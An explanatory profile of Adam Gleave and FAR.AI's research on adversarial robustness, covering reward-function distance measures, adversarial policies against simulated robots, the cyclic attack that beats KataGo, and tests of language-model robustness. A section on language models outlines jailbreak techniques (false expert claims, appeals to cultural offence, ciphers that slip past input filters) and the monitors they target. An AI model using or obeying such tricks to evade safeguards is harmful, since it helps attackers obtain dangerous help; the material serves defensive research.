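# Adam Gleave on adversarial robustness and FAR.AI's strategy for AI safety

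## Who is Adam Gleave, and what is adversarial robustness?

Adam Gleave is a British machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI and tests the models that large AI companies release. Most of his work concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a system performs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A system can do very well by every ordinary measure and still have little adversarial robustness. Newspapers covered one example, KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Gleave and his colleagues beat it with an opponent that had not learned to play Go better than KataGo. The opponent won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, according to Gleave's staff page at FAR.AI, *Adam Gleave*.

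### Career and roles

Gleave earned two computer science degrees at Cambridge, then worked for most of a year at GSA Capital, a quantitative hedge fund. He says he devised a futures trading strategy there that the firm put into use. In 2017 he began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In a mentor profile for the Foresight Institute, he says he was fortunate to belong during those years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that works on getting AI systems to do what people want.

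Gleave interned twice at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during his doctorate. In 2019 he worked with Jan Leike on EPIC, a way to measure how much two reward functions differ, which became one of his main early results. In 2021 he worked with Geoffrey Irving on estimating when a language reward model's scores are uncertain. He finished in 2022 with a thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, whose first half is about learning what people want and whose second half is about attacks. The thesis starts from the problem that machine learning does very well on average at tasks with a simple, written-down goal but struggles with many of the harder tasks in the real world.

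FAR.AI started in the same year, with a more modest role than it has now. It was first called the Fund for Alignment Research, and its July 2022 launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, named four leaders: Ethan Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. They had noticed that many safety researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution that could hire them, so they offered "a technical team as a service". That December, Open Philanthropy, a funder that had already supported Gleave's doctorate with a fellowship, recommended a grant of $625,000, according to its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. FAR.AI now runs its own research, holds workshops and has a team that tests AI models by attacking them. The team tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments, including the European Union's AI Office, according to AI Frontiers'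 *Adam Gleave*.

On his website, Gleave lists three board seats outside FAR.AI, at METR, the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). METR is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The Safe AI Forum developed within FAR.AI from 2023 and later became independent. It organises meetings where scientists from different countries discuss extreme risks from AI. LISA is a research centre that gives office space to small safety organisations and training programmes.

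In June 2026, the European Commission named 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Gleave among them. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and alerts it to systemic risks. In October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. FAR.AI tests models for a company and for the regulator that oversees it, while Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, advises that regulator. The Commission appoints panel members in a personal capacity and publishes their declarations of interest.

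### Learning from rewards

Much of Gleave's early work is on attacking systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. It chooses each action using a rule called its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A reward function scores each step, and training pushes the agent towards higher scores.

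Take a simulated robot that has to learn penalty kicks. It observes the position of its own joints, of the ball and of the goalkeeper, and its actions are forces at its joints. The designer might give it a reward of +1 for a goal and −1 for a miss. At first it flails and falls over. After each batch of attempts the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which tended to come before goals grow more likely, and actions which tended to come before misses grow less likely. Over millions of steps the algorithm tries to raise the total

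$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less. Nothing in that sum mentions running or kicking. Any behaviour that raises the total will do, including behaviour that the designer never had in mind.

A penalty taker also needs a good goalkeeper to practise against. Self-play provides one by training the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, relied on this method. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Gleave told Filan (2020) that self-play covers only a small part of the space of possible opponents. The opponents all try to win, which one would expect to make the agent tough, but they are all rather like the agent itself. Beating them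 is good evidence of general strength if a player who beats another also beats everyone the other can beat. That isn't true in rock-paper-scissors, and in more complicated games nobody can tell by looking whether it is.

Goals and misses are easy to score. For most things that people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer to a medical question, nobody can write the scoring rule down. The usual way out is to learn the rule too. A reward model is a reward function that is itself a trained network, usually learned from human judgements. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until its scores predict their choices. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

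$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that if the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that about 73% of people would choose A. The developer then trains a policy to get high scores from the reward model. This has an awkward side. The policy is now searching, with a great deal of computing power, for whatever the reward model scores highly, and if the reward model has blind spots, the search may well end up in one of them. No villain is needed for this to look a lot like an attack.

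### The panda and the gibbon

The standard example of an attack comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a label and a confidence level. Gleave (2023) opened *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, with a photograph of a panda that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had made famous. A classifier correctly labels it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The attacker then adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier mislabels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

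The pattern looks like television static, and people often describe it as noise, but there is nothing random about it. The recipe is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $J$ a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that makes the answer worse. The attacker uses only the direction, moving every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$. Each change has almost no effect alone, but a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 such values, and the effects add up because every change pushes towards a worse answer.

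Gleave uses Goodfellow's definition of an adversarial example, which is any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. The change to the input can be visible. The lecture includes photographs that had only been rotated, in which a classifier mistook a revolver for a mousetrap and a vulture for an orangutan.

Such examples show that a system can do well on average and still fail against an attacker. Average-case performance is the share of ordinary inputs that a system handles correctly. Worst-case performance is how it does on the most damaging input that anyone could give it. Suppose a classifier gets 999 photographs in 1,000 right. That average may be all that matters for sorting holiday pictures, but an attacker can search for the failures. Someone who tries 1,000 random pictures has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fails, and can then use that picture every time. An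 attacker with access to the gradient may need only a single step to create a picture that fails.

### What the attacker can see and change

"The most damaging input that anyone could give it" means little without a limit on the attacker. Someone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings at will can certainly make it fall over. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and change. In the panda attack, the attacker can see everything inside the network, so they can compute the gradient, and they may change every pixel, but only slightly.

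Gleave's first well-known contribution was to object that this threat model fits few real agents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in the street, not by adding noise to chosen pixels or making a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, which rivals will see, but cannot alter anyone else's orders. So in their experiments, on simulated robots, the attacker was the other player in the game. It could watch how the victim (the fixed, already trained agent under attack) behaved, without access to its weights, and could influence the victim's observations only by moving its own body. An adversarial policy is an agent trained in this way to beat one fixed opponent by exploiting its mistakes.

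That threat model favours the attacker in one respect, because the victim stays frozen while the attacker practises against it for millions of steps. Gleave told Filan that he has some sympathy for the victim. If someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, he said, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something very stupid. This is a fair reason not to read too much into any single defeat. The paper argues that where safety matters, engineers normally validate a system and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults, which means a real attacker would also face a frozen victim. This defence seems right for a system that a company ships unchanged to many customers, but weaker for one that its operators watch and update.

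The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the system, add them to its training with the correct response, and repeat. It has given some of the best results of any defence for image classifiers. Its weakness is that the defender trains on attacks already found, and the attacker can then look for new ones. In his thesis, Gleave judged it ineffective for the game-playing agents he had studied, though he found that training against a varied population of opponents made attacks harder to find.

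### From pixels to prompts

Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, brought the same problem to many more people. A capable model could write instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack, so developers add safeguards to stop it from helping with harmful requests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview, Gleave described the usual layers. Developers train the model to refuse. Separate monitors check the user's message, the model's written reasoning and its answer. Other systems track accounts over time for signs of abuse.

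A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. It is the language-model counterpart of the altered panda, but tends to look quite different. Gleave said that many of the most effective techniques resemble "social engineering a rather credulous individual". The attacker claims to be a licensed expert, says that refusing is deeply offensive in their culture, or writes the request in a simple letter-swapping cipher that the model can decode but the input filter cannot. Few of these techniques work alone, so attackers combine them. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it draws detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm, such as explosives.

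Jailbreaking a language model is also harder in one respect than fooling an image classifier. The attacker needs only one wrong label from a classifier, but a useful jailbreak has to keep the model helping over thousands of words without any monitor noticing. This is partly why Gleave, who spent most of a decade convinced that robustness was unsolvable, now thinks defenders with the right technology have the advantage against this kind of misuse.

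Red-teaming means attacking a system with its developer's or a government's consent to find its weaknesses. It may use exactly the same techniques as a criminal attack, but differs in having consent. Without that consent, probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain about on behalf of independent researchers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

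FAR.AI's red-teaming shows how an average can mislead. Its 2026 comparison of leading models included a set of questions that stated their malicious purpose outright. With no attack, the models refused almost all of these, so an ordinary safety test would have given them close to full marks. Attackers using a jailbreak found it barely harder to get answers to these questions than to questions that hid their purpose.

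In his 2023 lecture, Gleave gave two possible explanations for a result like that. Either the victim was never much good, or the attack is very strong. These call for different responses, since better training might fix a weak victim without stopping a strong attack. Throughout his work on reward functions, robots, Go programs and language models, Gleave has examined what we can learn from a system's good performance in ordinary tests about how it behaves under deliberate pressure.

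## How did Gleave's early research test reward functions and trained agents?

Nobody can tell what a reward model rewards by reading its weights, so the usual check is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It is slow because every candidate needs its own training run. It can also mislead, because a good reward function will produce a bad policy if training fails, and a bad reward function can still produce a good policy. Suppose an agent can reach states A, B and C, which its user ranks in that order. If the agent has learned to rank them A, C, B, it will still go to A, and the test won't reveal the mistake. But if something later blocks the way to A, the agent will go to C, which the user likes least.

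Gleave and his co-authors proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures how far a learned reward function is from a reference one without training any policy. They believed it was the first measure of its kind.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from the other will not do, because very different numbers can call for the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every total and changes no choice. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which designers use to give a learner hints. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

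$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential might be higher when a simulated penalty taker is near the ball, so that the agent earns a small reward for approaching and loses it for moving away. Over a whole run, almost all of the shaping terms cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, discounted once, subtracts it. In the long run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's actions can't affect it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best.

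EPIC removes the shaping first and the scale second. The first step puts each reward function $R$ into a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the state, action and next state of one step, or transition. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random from distributions the method's user chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. A higher potential at $s$ lowers both the reward for this step and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The term with $s'$ cancels the effect of the potential at $s'$ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

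The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms, over a sample of transitions from what the paper calls a coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling the rewards doesn't change the distance. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

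A small example has two states, A and B, and a single action, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and all distributions uniform. $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 for arriving at B. $R_2$ is $R_1$ plus shaping, with potential 0 at A and 2 at B, so the step from B to A has a reward of 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2.

| | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $R_2$ | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Canonical form of $R_1$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
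| Canonical form of $R_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two functions are equivalent, but their raw rewards have a correlation of about 0.71, which gives a distance of about 0.38. Under $R_2$, the average reward is 1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B and 0 overall. The canonical value of the step from A to B is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Calculating the other entries the same way shows that the two canonical rows match, so the EPIC distance is 0.

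### How far to trust a small distance

Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the total a policy earns under $R_A$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

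where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if the coverage distribution rarely samples the transitions that the two policies make. With broad enough coverage the bound holds however the environment behaves, including in conditions that nobody has tested. As a number it is very loose. Under uniform coverage $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which for 1,000 states and 10 actions is 10 million. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but the case for trusting a distance of 0.05 has to come from experiments.

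In the simplest experiment, a point accelerates left or right along a line towards a target. EPIC put equivalent reward functions less than 0.001 apart. The team had also devised two alternative measures, one that correlates the total rewards of whole episodes and one that searches for the nearest equivalent reward function. These gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 for one equivalent pair. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for the same rewards would have taken more than four hours.

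The harder experiment used a maze in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The team learned four reward models by different methods and measured their distance from the true reward, using transitions from a policy that moved at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward model, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

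| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
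| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned models, the distance predicts success well, even in the changed maze. It also revealed problems in the two reward models learned from demonstrations. That method trains a policy alongside the reward model, and in the original maze those policies did fine, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so anyone who judged the reward models by them would have accepted both.

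The last row is Mirage, a reward function that the team designed to break EPIC. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and the expert is even less likely to, so on either of those samples Mirage looks closer to the truth than any learned model. The mixture reaches the spot often enough to expose the error. Policies trained on Mirage did as badly as the worst in the table, presumably because training led them to the false target. Training policies, though slower, therefore caught a fault that EPIC missed when its coverage was poorly chosen. This is a problem for anyone worried that a capable model may exploit its reward model, since the dangerous errors would be in places that ordinary data seldom reach.

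### Impossible transitions, and STARC

The canonical form samples the next state independently of the current one, so computing it requires scoring physically impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward model's output on such transitions is close to meaningless. They give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which the model could score arbitrarily because nothing similar appears in its training data.

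In a task that involved steering between bouncing balls, they trained one reward model on real transitions and another on randomly paired states. Policies trained on the two models did equally well, with returns of 12.0 and 11.9, but the first model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690 and the second's was 0.014. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two models in the wrong order. It put a model learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from reward labels (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on the first had returns of 32.8 and policies trained on the second had returns of 82.3.

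Wulfe and colleagues proposed a variant of EPIC, DARD, that draws next states from a model of how the environment changes. It ranks the reward functions correctly in Reacher, though only narrowly (0.064 against 0.050). DARD relies on the environment behaving the same way after deployment. It also works poorly where neighbouring transitions all earn similar rewards, as in the maze from the EPIC paper. The objection to EPIC is strong for learned reward functions, which EPIC was mainly for, but weaker for hand-written ones, which may have sensible values everywhere.

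Gleave himself co-wrote the most thorough criticism. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. They first object to what EPIC's bound measures the loss against. The size of the rewards, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, can be enormous even where the best and worst policies earn nearly the same, so a small EPIC distance is compatible with losing most of what there was to win. For a STARC distance $d$, if $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

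$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is the expected total under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant. The loss is now a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results. The bound also covers any two policies, whereas the original theorem for EPIC covered only the best ones, which real training seldom reaches.

They also object that the EPIC distance can be large even when following the wrong reward function would cause no loss. In the two-state world above, the EPIC distance between $R_1$ and its negative is 1, the maximum, but an agent with only one available action cannot lose anything by following the wrong one. Any STARC distance between the two is 0. STARC distances achieve this by also ignoring how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action, so a certain reward of 1 counts the same as a coin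 toss between 0 and 2. A large STARC distance therefore means that some pair of policies would produce a large loss.

The EPIC paper had already pointed out that no distance can offer this second guarantee in every environment at once, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward. STARC therefore has to be computed for a particular environment, while EPIC was meant to hold across all of them. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimates were noisier in Reacher, where the STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, though the ranking of the rewards was still correct.

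All three measures need a reference reward, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggested looking for clusters of similar reward models, reasoning that models trained in different ways are more likely to be right if they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models all learned from the same mistaken judgements. Researchers still use EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tracked successive reward functions for simulated robots and found almost no correlation between their EPIC distance from the reference and the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on one benchmark and +0.08 on another). This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, because a tiny distance is enough for a good policy, but many distant reward functions can also train one.

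### Beating a robot by falling over

An agent trained on the right reward can still fail against an opponent unlike any it has faced. *Adversarial Policies*, which Gleave and his colleagues presented in 2020, tests for this weakness by training an opponent to beat the agent.

Learning a two-player game is hard partly because the other player keeps changing. Freezing the victim removes the difficulty. Suppose $T$ gives the next state from the current state $s$ and the two players' actions, $a_\alpha$ for the attacker and $a_v$ for the victim. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ never changes, the attacker faces

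$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

which is an ordinary one-player problem. The victim has become part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the rest.

The victims were simulated robots that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only at the end of each game. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

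In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. A blocker using the adversarial policy won 86% without ever standing up. It fell down and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the victim's view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value and left its weights unchanged. This masked victim beat the adversarial policy in 99% of games, but it did worse against the normal blocker, whose wins rose from 47% to 78%. The adversarial policy had therefore been winning by influencing what the victim saw. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking of skill fits these players, because the mask helped the victim against one opponent and hurt it against the other.

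The adversarial policy won by finding particular positions that triggered particular mistakes in the victim. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the defeats. The team also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force, and both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but a goalkeeper wins there whenever the kicker fails to score. The adversarial policy pushed the victims' internal activations far from their normal range, but the random opponent pushed them nearly as far and did little harm in most games.

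Results were weaker in sumo, where a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the attacker could not simply lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45%, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse with four-legged "ant" bodies. The team had predicted this, on the theory that an attack gets easier when the attacker controls more numbers in the victim's observations (24 for a humanoid's joints, 15 for an ant's). But ants are also harder to knock over, as Gleave conceded to Filan. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) gives cleaner evidence for the theory. In a simple pushing game, Czempin and Gleave could find no adversarial policy until they let the players send each other meaningless symbols, which gave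 the attacker more control over the victim's observations without changing the physics.

### Training the victim to resist

The team also tried adversarial training, retraining the victim against the attacker that had beaten it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversarial policy's wins from 87% to about 10%, but the victim lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing normal games into the training reduced this problem, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. When the team attacked the retrained victims again, the new attackers won at least as often as the first had.

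The new attackers won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to actual blocking. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that many rounds of such training might remove the attacks that work by confusion. The forum post *Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning* describes repeated rounds in the same game, which kept producing new kinds of attacker, including one that did the splits.

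Czempin and Gleave trained a victim against a varied group of up to 80 opponents at once. In a game of laser tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a victim that had trained by self-play for 25 million. The attacker generally needed more steps when the victim had trained against a larger group, but the amount of training required for the victim rose in proportion to the group's size. In the pushing game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant benefit.

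Self-play should in theory lead towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. An adversarial policy that wins more often than the usual opponent proves that training did not reach one. Failing to find an attack is inconclusive, because the victim may be robust or the attacker may not have trained long enough.

The experiments with simulated robots did not show whether stronger systems have the same weakness. The victims had been among the best agents of their type, but Gleave told Filan that the kickers were "not about to win the World Cup". They also react to each moment without looking ahead. A program such as AlphaGo plays out possible continuations before it moves, so an attacker would have to fool it even after it had checked where a bad move leads. In 2020 Gleave suspected that a Go network playing without search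 would still be vulnerable to this kind of attack, and that one with search would be much harder to beat.

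## Can superhuman Go programs and language models be made robust?

In 2020, Gleave guessed that a Go program that searches ahead would be much harder to beat than one that doesn't. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They expected KataGo to be hard to beat because an early version had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and the version they attacked had trained for far longer. Self-play should also have removed any weakness that was easy to find.

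### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo uses both to search ahead, trying a promising move, then a likely reply, and so on. It then plays the move that looks best after the search. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

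The attacker could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, as anyone running a copy of the program can, but had no access to the weights or gradients. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary had much the same design as KataGo, but it trained against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself, which required a change to its search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary plays nothing like KataGo, so its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. These predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's own search. The team also built a version that simulated that search in full, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, and the simpler version was good enough for most purposes.

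The adversary's network started from random weights, which encouraged it to explore odd weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. Because it would have learned slowly if it lost every game, the team first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions whenever it was winning often enough, and finally gave KataGo increasing amounts of search.

### From a scoring trick to a real blunder

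The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, the stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them.

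Critics dismissed this as a quirk of the scoring rules, and the trick does reveal little about how well KataGo understands Go. But KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, so passing was still a mistake. The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The team then reran the whole attack and got an adversary that wins in a completely different way.

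In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones all at once by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of connected stones. The adversary then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo has time to save the ring, and a human player would, but KataGo's network treats it as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

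This "cyclic" adversary needed just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. It did not depend on the patch, as its results against the unpatched KataGo in the table show.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search does help, but no practical amount of it is enough, so Gleave's guess was half right.

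Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An adversary this bad at Go should not have won any. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring against several of the best programs.

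### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had argued that loops like this fade as players get stronger, which would make self-play safer at the highest levels, but this loop includes a superhuman program.

KataGo is far better than any human against an opponent who is simply trying to play good Go, which is what people usually mean by "superhuman". The title of one forum post, *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore seems too strong. The word is wrong only if it suggests that no human can beat the program, or that the program makes no mistakes a human would avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) turns the second idea into a separate standard, calling a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human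 would not commit. KataGo is superhuman on average but does not meet this standard.

### Three defences

Go should be a good setting for achieving robustness because the programs are extremely strong, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves, and a player can explain the ring to a beginner in minutes. Tseng and colleagues, again including Gleave, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

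In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on some self-play games that started from positions where a ring was already forming. These were a small share of its games, at first 0.08%, but they stopped the original adversary almost completely. By May 2023 that adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. Wu kept adding positions, including some from the newest attacks, and Tseng and colleagues kept finding new versions of the ring attack. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

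For the second defence, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could win again or had used up its computing budget. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against. It still often lost to the last adversary, which trained after KataGo had finished, and to another that had never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo.

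The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. The team therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but still lost to the ring attack.

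| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Two-stone gift | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
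| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help. When the victim searched more, the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning, whereas the original adversary had kept winning against the original KataGo. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of its victim's training compute, but the victim's total includes learning to play Go, which makes the attacker's advantage look larger. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Resisting a known attack therefore takes little compute, but learning to resist one attack did little to help KataGo resist the next, even though the rings look nearly the same to a person.

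Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. Both players share the same blind spot, so neither exploits it. The researchers suggest training against many more kinds of attack, using methods that look for strategies self-play misses, or letting the program keep learning while under attack. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the 56% figure doesn't show how a current one would do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

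### Does robustness come with size?

Language models improve at most things as they grow, so they may also become harder to fool. Another FAR.AI team tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024), using models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights, which were small even then. Most were classifiers for simple tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The team used automated attacks to alter texts that a model had classified correctly, then counted how often its answer became wrong.

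Larger language models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. Size made no difference when models compared the lengths of two words.

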